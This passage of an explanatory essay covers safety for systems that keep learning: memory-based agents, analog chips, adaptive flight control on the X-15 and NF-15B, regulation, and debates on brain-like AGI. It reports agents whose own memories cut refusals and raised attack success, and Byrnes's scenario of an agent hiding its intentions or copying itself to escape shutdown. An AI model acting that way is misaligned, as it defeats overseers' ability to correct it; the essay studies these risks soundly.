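Herd's argument applies even if an agent's weights never change, because the agent could write its new belief in a memory file and read it again the next day. For each task, the agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) retrieves a relevant skill from an external library, carries it out with a frozen language model, and uses the result to revise the library. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent stored verdicts on its work and corrections to it, then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

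Such agents can also become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it accumulated strategies from its own work. With these strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) built a memory to resemble one that had gone wrong through use, and found that removing it made attacks succeed much less often.

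A frozen model with a memory file is still a fixed function, but its input includes both the request and the notes. The notes will come from experience the agent has not had yet, so the developer faces the same problem of unknown future data. If the developer ran all 3,000 tests in the earlier example with an empty memory, the results would provide little assurance about how the agent would behave with six months of notes.

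Notes do have an advantage when something goes wrong, because deleting them brings back exactly the system that passed the tests, as long as the weights have not changed. Undoing a weight change requires a saved copy of the old weights, which is easy to keep on some chips and very difficult on others.

### Hinton's mortal computation

The difficulties described so far can all arise on ordinary hardware. Analog hardware adds another, which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls mortal computation. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, summarises his argument. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing so that the same program runs identically on different machines. A system that learns could give up this property and exploit the peculiarities of one low-power analog chip,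 but what it had learned would be lost when that chip failed.

An analog version of the mail filter shows why copying the weights does not help. Suppose a circuit on chip A strengthens the attachment signal by 25%. Training on this chip produces a stored weight of 0.32, because 0.32 × 1.25 gives the required 0.4. The matching circuit on chip B weakens the signal by 20%, so chip B needs a stored weight of 0.5. If an engineer copies the 0.32 from chip A instead, its effect is only 0.32 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The stranger's fraud then scores 0.86 instead of 1, even if the other weight works perfectly.

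Some learning methods adapt to such peculiarities automatically. In equilibrium propagation, an analog circuit settles twice for each example, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. Because both voltages are measured on the circuit itself, the method can compensate for flaws that nobody has identified. The resulting weights are fitted to that circuit and may not work well in another.

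*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a survey by Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), reaches the same practical conclusion. Engineers have to train an analog network, or at least adjust it, on each chip that will run it, so they cannot simply train it once and copy the weights. They may have to repeat the adjustment later because the stored weights can change over time.

"Mortal" may still be too strong a word. An engineer who measured both circuits in the mail filter could convert 0.32 into 0.5. Doing this for billions of interacting devices would be much harder, but one commenter on Hinton's argument guessed that a few hundred engineers could solve the problem in a few years. Hinton's alternative is to train the new chip to imitate the old one's outputs, which he describes as slow and painful. The imitation may also match the original on the training examples but differ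 on rare inputs, where an unexpected failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

### Testing copies and replaying histories

Exact copies need much less testing. If a company sells 1,000 identical digital robots with fixed weights, 3,000 tests on one robot establish the 0.1% bound for all 1,000. If each robot has an analog chip with its own peculiarities, the same assurance about every robot takes 3 million tests. Spreading 3,000 tests across the robots would bound their average failure rate, but could easily miss a few bad chips.

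The digital robots lose much of this advantage once they start learning separately, because each has different experiences. Hinton points out that digital copies can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. That would keep the robots identical, though it could also spread a bad lesson to all of them.

Digital hardware also lets developers investigate a failure by replaying it. Suppose a robot that learns during use breaks a glass on Friday. Its developers load the weights they saved on Monday, feed in the week's recorded inputs with the same order and random numbers, and get Friday's weights again. They can then leave out one lesson at a time to find which one caused the accident. The replay has to include every part of the robot's state that affects learning, such as the traces of recent spikes. It also has to repeat the order of the calculations, since parallel processors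 may add numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded.

The storage this requires depends on the size of the network. The object learner on Loihi 2 has 384,000 weights of one byte each, so saving all of them every minute for a month would take about 17 gigabytes. The same schedule would take about 86 million gigabytes for a model with a trillion two-byte weights. Developers of a large model would have to save the weights less often and rely on recorded inputs to fill the gaps between saves.

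Digital memory can fail too, for example when a high-energy particle flips a stored bit. In *RobustNCL*, Putra, Zhou and Shafique (2026) simulated such faults in spiking networks that learned five pairs of handwritten digits in sequence. With one approach to continual learning, flipping one bit in ten million reduced accuracy from over 99% to 76%. Replacing any weight outside its normal range restored accuracy to over 99%. Engineers can also compare digital weights with a saved copy to find exactly which bits have changed.

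An analog chip does not allow an exact replay. Suppose two analog mail filters receive the same messages in the same order, and both quarantine any message that scores above 0.5. A borderline message scores 0.49 on one chip and 0.51 on the other, so the first filter delivers it and the second quarantines it. The first filter's user opens the message and reports it as fraud, and from then on the two filters learn from different data. Noise could cause the same split between two runs on a single chip.

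Such differences do not always grow. If both filters receive the right score for every message, training can correct their errors and bring their behaviour closer together, even though their stored weights differ. But training corrects only the errors that show up on its examples, so two filters that agree on common messages may still disagree on unusual ones.

Even with frozen weights, an analog chip's behaviour can change as its devices age. The developer of a digital model can remove one source of change by freezing it, but an analog chip may need some continued learning just to keep its behaviour constant. Ulmann and colleagues list continual learning on the device among the possible ways to compensate for its imperfections.

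| System | What can change its responses after testing | Can developers test an exact copy? | Can they replay its history exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, digital chip | New notes in its memory, rare hardware faults | Yes | Yes, with the saved inputs and notes |
| Changing weights, digital chip | The same, and every weight update | Yes, but only until the next update | Yes, with the saved state and inputs |
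| Fixed weights, analog chip | New notes, noise, ageing devices | No | No |
| Changing weights, analog chip | New notes, noise, ageing devices and every weight update | No | No |

Uncertainty about future experience therefore comes from learning, and moving the same learner to a different digital chip does not change that uncertainty. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker are digital, so developers can save their weights and copy them exactly. Copying and replay are harder on memristor arrays and on BrainScaleS-2, which stores its weights as exact numbers but uses analog circuits whose responses are inexact.

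## Constraining a system that keeps learning

Developers who cannot predict what a system will learn can still limit how much learning changes its behaviour. They can restrict which weights change, cap the size of the changes, allow learning only under certain conditions, save copies of the system to restore later, or add a fixed safety check outside the learner. Each method reduces the system's ability to adapt.

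### What each limit guarantees

The earlier mail filter example illustrates both the guarantees and the drawbacks. Harmless attachments from known senders lowered the filter's attachment weight from 0.4 to 0, so the stranger's fraud scored 0.6 instead of 1.

If the developer freezes the attachment weight and lets only the other one change, the harmless messages change neither weight, and the fraud still scores 1. But harmless attachments will always score 0.4, and the filter cannot reach weights of 0 and 1, which would score both kinds of message correctly. The object learner on Loihi 2 keeps its features frozen, with a similar trade-off.

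Alternatively, the developer could let each weight move by at most 0.1 from its tested value. The attachment weight would stop at 0.3, and the fraud would score 0.9. Since each input is at most 1, no score could change by more than 0.2. The drawback is that harmless attachments would still score 0.3 instead of 0. Capping each step without capping the total gives much less protection, because steps of 0.01 would bring the weight from 0.4 to 0 after 40 messages. In a deep network, even a cap on the total may guarantee little. If each of 20 layers could double a disturbance from the layer before, a tiny change in the first layer could grow a millionfold.

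A gate allows learning only in response to some signal. If the filter learned only from errors above 0.5, the harmless attachments, with an error of 0.4, would not change it, but it would never correct that error either. The signal could also be a person's approval, but a reviewer who checked each message separately would probably approve learning from all of them here, because every message is harmless and the damage comes from their combined effect on a shared weight.

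Restoring a saved copy brings back exactly the filter that passed its tests, at least on a digital chip. But someone must first notice the problem. If that takes three weeks, restoring the last good copy also erases anything useful the filter learned in that time, and it does not undo any fraud that got through.

Finally, the developer could add a fixed rule that quarantines every attachment from an unknown sender. The rule would keep the fraud out whatever the filter learned, but it would also block invoices from new customers, even after the filter had learned to recognise them. A fixed rule can guarantee only what its designer can define in advance, and an attachment or an aircraft's acceleration is much easier to define than harmful advice.

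### The X-15 accident

Aircraft engineers have been working on these trade-offs since the 1950s. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed from dense air, where a small movement of a control surface had a large effect, to air so thin that the surfaces had almost none. A controller therefore needed a different gain, the strength of its response to an error, at different heights. Too little gain makes an aircraft sluggish, and too much makes it overcorrect and oscillate.

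One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller monitored its output at the frequencies where instability would appear. It lowered the gain when oscillations at those frequencies passed a threshold and raised it otherwise. The MH-96 changed its own behaviour in flight without a person's approval, though it was not a neural network and adapted far less than a neural network could. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

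On 15 November 1967, an X-15 aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The trouble started with a motor in a wingtip experiment, which had caused no problems at lower altitudes but had never been tested for high ones. About a minute after launch, at roughly 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces what followed. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel. Adams probably misread its heading because one instrument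 had two modes and did not clearly show which was on. He then switched to manual control and apparently forgot to turn off the MH-96.

The aircraft went into a spin, came out after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft and that turning off the MH-96 would probably have prevented them. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain.

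The adaptive controller therefore turned an emergency it had not caused into a fatal one. The fallback depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to use it.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and with a modern adaptive controller, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the modern controller completed the flight almost normally. Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. This conclusion goes further than the simulation can support, because the 80% loss was an assumption, the simulation did not reproduce every event of the real flight, and the modern controller's design allowed for exactly this type of fault.

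NASA has since used adaptation more cautiously. Its Space Launch System rocket has a controller with fixed gains and a simple adaptive part that raises or lowers the overall response. Engineers tested the controller in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories (NASA, 2015). In the same article, Jeb Orr, who helped analyse the X-15 accident, says that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the MH-96's oscillation. A classical method of calculating when a control system will oscillate did predict it.

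### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA's later experiments on a modified F-15 came closer to continual learning. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, while three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, learned in flight to add corrections to its commands. The networks updated their weights 80 times a second on ordinary processors. To test them, engineers simulated a failure by freezing one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. When the pilot then pulled the nose up, the aircraft gave half the usual response and also rolled.

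The engineers capped the size of each weight and added dead zones that stopped the networks learning from small errors. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) explains that the dead zones were 20% larger than the errors of a healthy aircraft in moderately aggressive manoeuvres, so that the networks would not keep adapting when nothing was wrong.

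With the networks on, pitch control generally improved, but one pilot found himself rocking the damaged aircraft from side to side as he tried to correct its roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that changing one roll weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 would have fixed the problem. The network never made this change because the errors during the rocking stayed within the dead zone, which prevented needless learning when the aircraft was healthy.

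*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes the redesign. In the first version, one input to each of the pitch and roll networks came from the same error that drove learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction and raise the controller's gain. The higher gain, combined with a delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds, encouraged oscillations, much as high gain had on the X-15. The engineers replaced the input, shrank the dead zones and added weight decay. They also slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres, when large errors could cause sudden weight changes.

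Pilots rated how well they could hold formation with the tail surface frozen, on a scale where lower is better. The average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the first networks and 3 after the redesign. In rolling manoeuvres, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without learning and 7 with the redesigned networks. Burken and colleagues caution that a firm comparison would need more ratings.

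In another test, engineers deliberately made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, at one setting, learning raised the phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees. Phase margin indicates how much extra lag the control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. But when the pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre, the weights kept changing instead of settling, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed commands more closely but had less protection against rapid oscillations. The learning rule reduced a measured error that did not include stability.

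### The safety check around the F-15's networks

The engineers worried most that a faulty network might suddenly push a control surface as far as it would go. Their first safeguard returned the aircraft to its conventional controller if its motion exceeded set limits. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulation in which this safeguard acted too late. It reacted at 6 g, or six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

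The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which checks the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. The limiter surrounds each command with a window that follows it slowly. Commands can change quickly inside the window, but a command that keeps moving in the same direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. If a pitch command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second, the conventional system takes over again. With the limiter, the peak in the same simulated failure fell to about 2.3 g.

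This check works without any information about what the network has learned or why. It requires a measurable danger and a safe fallback, and the F-15 had both. The conventional controller could fly the plane even with the frozen tail surface, though less comfortably. One drawback was that pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window moved. In some simulations of the largest failures, the limiter also turned the network off almost immediately, when its help would have mattered most. According to a later presentation by Bosworth, only very aggressive pilot inputs triggered the safeguards in flight.

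A system that gives medical advice, for example, would be harder to protect this way. Its designers would need a check that recognises dangerous advice and a fallback that still helps the patient, because refusing to answer may be safe in some cases but harmful in others.

### How a Lyapunov proof bounds the error

The F-15's designers also had a mathematical argument that learning would not make the errors grow without limit. They used a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which involves finding a quantity that combines all the errors and showing that it can never increase, even while the weights are changing.

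Suppose *e* is the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired roll rates, and *g* is the gap between the network's weight and the value it should have. The network's input is *x*. A simple model of the aircraft and its learning rule is:

rate of change of *e* = −*e* + *gx*

rate of change of *g* = −*ex*

The −*e* means that the conventional controller would remove the error by itself if the weight were right. The *gx* is the disturbance from the wrong weight. Now define *V* = *e*² + *g*². By the ordinary rules of calculus, its rate of change is:

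2*e*(−*e* + *gx*) + 2*g*(−*ex*) = −2*e*² + 2*egx* − 2*egx* = −2*e*²

The two terms with *g* cancel, and −2*e*² is never positive, so *V* can never increase. If *e* starts at 3 and *g* at 4, *V* starts at 9 + 16 = 25. From then on, neither *e* nor *g* can exceed 5 in size, whatever commands the pilot gives.

The proof does not show that the weight reaches its correct value. If *e* and *x* are both 0, nothing changes, even if *g* is still 4. The proof also does not guarantee that an aircraft will be pleasant or safe to fly. Larson and colleagues report a Lyapunov proof that the F-15's errors and weights would stay within bounds, but the first networks caused oscillations. A bounded error can still oscillate, and the bound may be larger than a pilot can tolerate.

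The cancellation also requires designers to know which way each control surface pushes, though not the correct weight. If the surface in the example worked backwards, the two terms would add up instead of cancelling, and *V* could grow. The model must also have the right form, including a conventional controller that works when the weight is correct. Steady gusts of wind would add another term and could make the weight grow slowly even while the error stayed small. Designers counter this with dead zones, caps or a pull towards zero.

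Designing the modern X-15 controller required still more knowledge. Its designers assumed they knew how far the control surfaces could move, and they based the controller on models of the aircraft at ten points along the planned flight. The stability result behind it, from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, holds only if the commands change slowly enough.

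Nobody has a comparable model of a chatbot. A designer would need an equation for how each weight affects something like compliance with harmful requests, and a reliable way to measure that compliance during use. A Lyapunov proof is therefore not yet feasible for a language model that learns from conversations, though it is a realistic goal for a small network that steadies a robot's arm, whether that network runs on Loihi 2 or an ordinary processor.

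### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators face the same problem as developers, because approval usually rests on tests of one version. The European Union's AI Act includes systems that adapt after deployment in its definition of an AI system. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system that learned only from the candidates it recommended would get no data showing that it had been wrong to reject others.

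High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the original assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might let software that detects fractures retrain on new scans, as long as each version still finds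 at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically.

European aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and then stay frozen. It excludes learning in operation, so it offers no route to approval for a network like the F-15's.

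Specifying changes in advance suits systems that learn within narrow limits. A manufacturer could state that a household robot may learn up to 300 objects, that its feature extractor will stay frozen, and that a fixed check will limit its grip force. It would be much harder to describe in advance what an assistant might learn from years of conversation. Its manufacturer could instead specify tests that every update must pass before use, but the assistant would then learn in batches rather than continuously. Neither approach depends on the kind of chip the system uses.

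### Whether neuromorphic systems escape regulation

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that the chip does matter, because neuromorphic systems escape three common tools of AI regulation: thresholds based on computing power, inspection of weights, and documentation of training data.

The thresholds count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of conventional AI. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. Kashif and colleagues point out that spiking chips work differently, so counting these operations could miss a powerful system. Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion weights about 73 times as efficiently as an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

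But NorthPole runs fixed weights trained elsewhere, while the Act's threshold concerns training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training this model on 4 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, whichever chip later runs the model. The efficiency comparison is also uneven, because NorthPole handled a batch of 28 requests and the H100 only one.

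The argument would be stronger for a large spiking network trained on neuromorphic chips from the start, because regulators would need another way to measure its training. No such network exists yet, and the AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Many rules do not depend on computing power. Kashif and colleagues worry about medical devices and self-driving cars, but a heart monitor needs approval because of its medical use, however few operations it performs.

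Their claim that on-chip learning makes weights hard to record, freeze or reproduce is too broad. It is true of analog chips and memristors, but engineers can read and save the exact weights of digital chips such as Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker. They can also inspect weights that are constantly changing. During the F-15 flights, engineers in the control room watched the networks' weights on a live display. Understanding what a trillion weights mean is far harder, but that problem is just as serious for a frozen language model.

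Kashif and colleagues suggest that chips flag every weight change and report the share of weights that changed in a given period. This requires access to the chip's internal changes. A sudden rise could reveal unexpected learning or tampering. The measure would add little overhead and would not expose the weights, but a low share would not show that a system was safe. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training a small LoRA adapter on harmless data was often enough to weaken refusals. The flags also do not show how large a change was or what it affected.

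They also propose that regulators require manufacturers to publish the energy a chip uses per output. Their example is Renner and colleagues' figure for classifying a handwritten digit, which comes from the version that did not learn. The learning version used far more energy, so a standard based on such a figure could miss the learning that concerns them.

The argument about data is the most convincing. A system that learns from its surroundings has no finished training set to document, and the people near it may not have agreed to take part. Recording everything it learns from would help auditors but could make the privacy problem worse. A home assistant that updated its weights on a graphics processor would raise the same problems.

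Kashif and colleagues also recommend that regulators classify systems by whether their weights are static, change continuously through learning or change through analog processes. This classification would be more useful than a special category for neuromorphic chips. It would group NorthPole with conventional processors that run frozen models, and a learning system on Loihi 2 with the same system on a Jetson.

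## Whether resemblance to the brain makes a system harder to make safe

An older argument about safety holds that a partial copy of the brain would be an especially dangerous kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as capable as people at most or all intellectual tasks. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom describes what he calls "neuromorphic AI" as a system that borrows elements from biology without being fully realistic. The term does not refer to a kind of chip, so a program that copied the cortex's learning principles would count even if it ran on a graphics processor, while an ordinary image classifier running on IBM's TrueNorth chip would not.

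### Bostrom's objection to partial copies

Bostrom compares several routes to AGI. Programmers could work out the principles of intelligence mathematically or borrow some principles from the brain. They could also emulate a whole brain by slicing a preserved one, scanning the slices, mapping its connections from the scans and running the result on a computer.

Bostrom prefers the mathematical route to the neuromorphic one because it would force the programmers to understand what they were building. Engineers who copied parts of the brain might succeed without knowing why, just as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate's answers. Bostrom would like developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system will behave as it becomes more intelligent.

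Emulation also requires little understanding, but a good enough copy would keep the original person's beliefs, desires and personality. A partial copy might lack both a person's values and a clean design. *Neuromorphic AI*, a short reference entry on the LessWrong forum, gives the same two reasons for considering neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three.

Before Bostrom's book, most participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought whole brain emulation would offer a safer way to reach AGI (Salamon, 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*). Bostrom worries that research on emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI first, so people who funded the safest route could end up with the most dangerous one. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, adds that emulations themselves might be unsafe, because they might be accurate enough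 to do useful work before they were accurate enough to preserve human values, and because humans are often not very nice.

### The two premises behind the J-curve

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, separates the two premises. The first is that a system more like the brain will be messier and therefore harder to align, or give the goals its designers intend. The second is that a system very similar to the brain will already have human values. Together they imply that as resemblance increases, expected safety falls and then rises along a J-shaped curve.

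This shape depends on human values appearing only when the copy is nearly complete. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a clean design scores 10 for ease of alignment and 0 for built-in human values, a partial copy scores 6 and 1, and a full emulation scores 4 and 9. The totals are 10, 7 and 13, so the partial copy is the least safe. If the partial copy scored 5 for human values instead of 1, its total would be 11, and it would be safer than the clean design. Eth's curve is also a sketch, not a plot of data.

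The first premise seems weaker now than in 2014, because the main alternative to a brain-like system is now a large language model rather than a clean mathematical design, and no theorem guarantees how a language model will behave. Bostrom also objected to methods that rely on brute computing power, because they too can succeed without much understanding, and this describes language models fairly well. If language models also score 6 for ease of alignment, a partial copy of the brain is no worse by that measure.

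Neither premise depends on the type of chip. Moving a partial copy of the brain to a graphics processor would not help its designers understand it or give it human values. Hardware matters mainly because lower costs let people buy more computing power, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that people with more computing power need less understanding to build machine intelligence. Efficient neuromorphic chips could therefore make it easier to build systems without understanding them, but so could cheaper graphics processors.

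### Social drives and Herd's change of view

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, dispute both premises. They answer the first by arguing that every route to AGI faces intractable verification problems, because the world is unpredictable and developers cannot compute in advance whether each action a system might take is acceptable. Researchers could at least compare a brain-like system's behaviour and internal processes with those of people.

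Jilk and colleagues argue that a mind needs basic drives, such as curiosity and an interest in other people, to develop intelligence at all. Like hunger, these drives come before any concepts. If the researchers are right, a system's goals are not independent of its intelligence, contrary to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", and the drives that help it learn could also help make it friendly. They propose building in drives to care for others and cooperate, and raising the system among varied people who set good moral examples.

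They also suggest rewards that shrink as a drive is satisfied. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 for its first paperclip and half the previous reward for each one after that. Ten paperclips give it a total of 1.998, and the total can never exceed 2, so it has little reason to turn a city into paperclips. But it might still go to great lengths to stop anyone from taking the first ten, because limiting the total reward does not limit the effort the machine spends protecting it.

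The argument about verification shows that other routes are hard too, but not that a brain-like system is safe. Comparing a system with people is also most useful when the system closely copies the brain. Eth suggests that psychology and psychiatry could help detect antisocial tendencies in an emulation. The same tests could mislead when applied to a partial copy, because it might lack the parts that make them work in people.

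Seth Herd, who co-wrote the paper, has since become less optimistic. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its conclusions, which he says he only half accepted at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. In the discussion of the post, he writes that the approach is not adequate to align even a fairly human-like AGI.

Herd's first reason is that human social instincts are difficult to reverse-engineer, so an AGI probably won't have them. His second is that even people who have these instincts don't reliably behave well outside their own social setting, which an AGI would not share. He points out that ordinary people have taken part in atrocities, some because they had convinced themselves the victims deserved it and others because they feared for their families.

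A commenter replied that peer pressure causes much human wrongdoing and that a language model has no peers. But peer pressure also restrains people, and a machine without peers would lack that restraint.

Herd still thinks the comparison with people is a useful warning, because people have goals, deceive one another and can be more dangerous the more capable they are. He applies the comparison to agents built from language models, which run on ordinary processors.

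### Byrnes on the reward function

Byrnes offers a more detailed reason to expect intelligence without human values. In 2026 he revised his series on brain-like AGI and described the changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. He argues that the cortex largely learns from scratch, while evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem steer it. These mechanisms include the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

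Byrnes believes that all human desires, including compassion and a wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from this reward function. He notes that if programmers always set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to 0, it would act randomly forever and never begin to fight for justice. Neuroscientists have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting as well as aggression.

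If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the brain's learning machinery without copying what makes people care about each other. They would have to write their own reward function, and with the wrong one, the machine would not care whether people lived or died. Nobody knows what the right one would be. Byrnes says that researchers have studied how to maximise rewards far more than how to choose them, and he wants reward function design to become its own field.

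The division between learning and steering is controversial. Many evolutionary psychologists think that the cortex has specialised abilities from birth. If they are right, a copy of the cortex might include some innate social skills, but being able to understand people would not necessarily make it care about them.

Developers already correct bad reward functions by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if necessary turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can anticipate being turned off and plan around it. A capable agent might prepare for its programmers' intervention by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere, much as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch.

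This danger depends on the agent having preferences about the distant future. Byrnes does not think every agent must have them, and he notes that people also have other kinds of preferences. But he expects an agent with no preferences about the distant future to achieve little, and its developer to lose out to less careful competitors. He also doubts that the relative obedience of today's language models is reassuring, because he attributes it to their training by imitation.

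### Continual learning after "childhood"

Byrnes argues that continual learning makes the choice of reward function even more important. Developers can choose the environment where a machine first learns, but it will later learn from the real world, which they don't control. He compares this to children who move to a distant city and find that different habits and beliefs suit them better, whether their parents like it or not.

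Byrnes suggests that developers start by mostly ignoring this "childhood environment". He thinks that a machine's behaviour will eventually depend on its reward function and the world around it. This conflicts with Jilk and colleagues' hopes for a good upbringing. *Two paths forward*, an earlier chapter of Byrnes's series, calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough.

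Byrnes may underestimate the effects of early learning. In the networks that Mermillod and colleagues simulated, early learning made later learning harder. A machine's first habits could also affect which experiences it has later. Still, the experiments on refusals showed that developers cannot count on early learning to last.

Byrnes warns against relying on another safeguard, inspecting the machine's knowledge as it changes. If the machine had a million concepts and an expert needed an hour to understand each one, the first inspection would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. If learning then changed 1% of the concepts every month, keeping up would take about 60 full-time experts. AI tools could greatly reduce this work, but some knowledge, such as the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson, may be hard to describe at all. A company that keeps pausing its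 system for inspection could also fall behind one that doesn't.

Byrnes expects that brain-like AGI could run on an ordinary silicon chip, so a graphics processor could run the kind of learner that worries him. He also expects that programmers could simulate a body or hormones if intelligence turned out to need them. He does not think that plasticity alone makes a system brain-like. In computing terms, he writes, plasticity means only that an algorithm has variables that can change, such as a player's inventory in a video game. A chip with plastic synapses could therefore run a harmless sensor.

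In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes treats such drives as a possible starting point. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. He therefore agrees with Jilk and colleagues that the direction is promising, but disagrees with them about how much work remains. Herd's point about people outside their usual social setting is a problem for both views.

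### What neuroscience could contribute to safety

Mineault and colleagues argued in a 2024 preprint that the brain could be a source of ideas for making AI safer. One of them summarises the case in *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, published in The Transmitter, which describes three ways neuroscience might help.

The first is robustness. A vision system can correctly identify a photograph of a chihuahua, then confidently label it a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. Larger datasets and more computing power have not solved this problem. If researchers understood why human vision resists this kind of noise, they might build the same resistance into machines.

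Neuroscience might also help machines do what people mean instead of what they literally say. People interpret ambiguous instructions using context, social norms and guesses about what others are thinking, and researchers could study how the brain does this. Finally, neuroscientists have spent decades working out how complex biological networks function, and some of their methods can help check artificial ones.

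*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on what is known about animals and people, the only existing examples of general intelligence.

The Transmitter essay acknowledges that not everything about humans is safe, and recommends copying only the useful parts. Bostrom's argument is a reason for caution, because he fears this kind of selective copying. The risk depends largely on which parts researchers copy. Resistance to misleading images gives a system no new goals, although it could also make a dangerous system more reliable. A mechanism for modelling other minds could help a machine understand instructions or deceive the person who gave them.

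Methods for inspecting networks carry less of this risk because they do not require building a more brain-like machine. Byrnes's objections about scale and constant change would still apply to them. Researchers could test all three kinds of contribution on graphics processors, and the essay mainly calls for better tools and data for studying brains, not for new chips.

### Nanowire networks as a possible exception

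Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, make an argument about the hardware itself. They discuss networks of tiny wires made by placing a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle in a different arrangement each time. Electrical signals can then change how well the junctions between wires conduct, and even break or reconnect wires.

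Rager and Webster worry that such networks could become cheap to make outside specialised factories. If companies sold kits to researchers and later to hobbyists, governments would find it harder to monitor who was developing advanced AI. Long-term memory and better control over the networks' plasticity would increase their concern.

Current devices are far from that point. The network in Rager and Webster's comparison has about 160 million junctions, each directly connected to about four others, while a human brain has 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each. The network's memory is mostly short-term, and Rager and Webster knew of no training method that relied only on changing the junctions and wires. They expect an external digital computer to do the training at first, after which the network could run on its own. Used this way, it would not need to learn continually.

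Rager's own summary of *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional hardware, because of the large investments in conventional chips and the unsolved problems of manufacturing nanowire devices. Rager expects neuromorphic devices to be used mainly in specialised equipment that must run on little energy.

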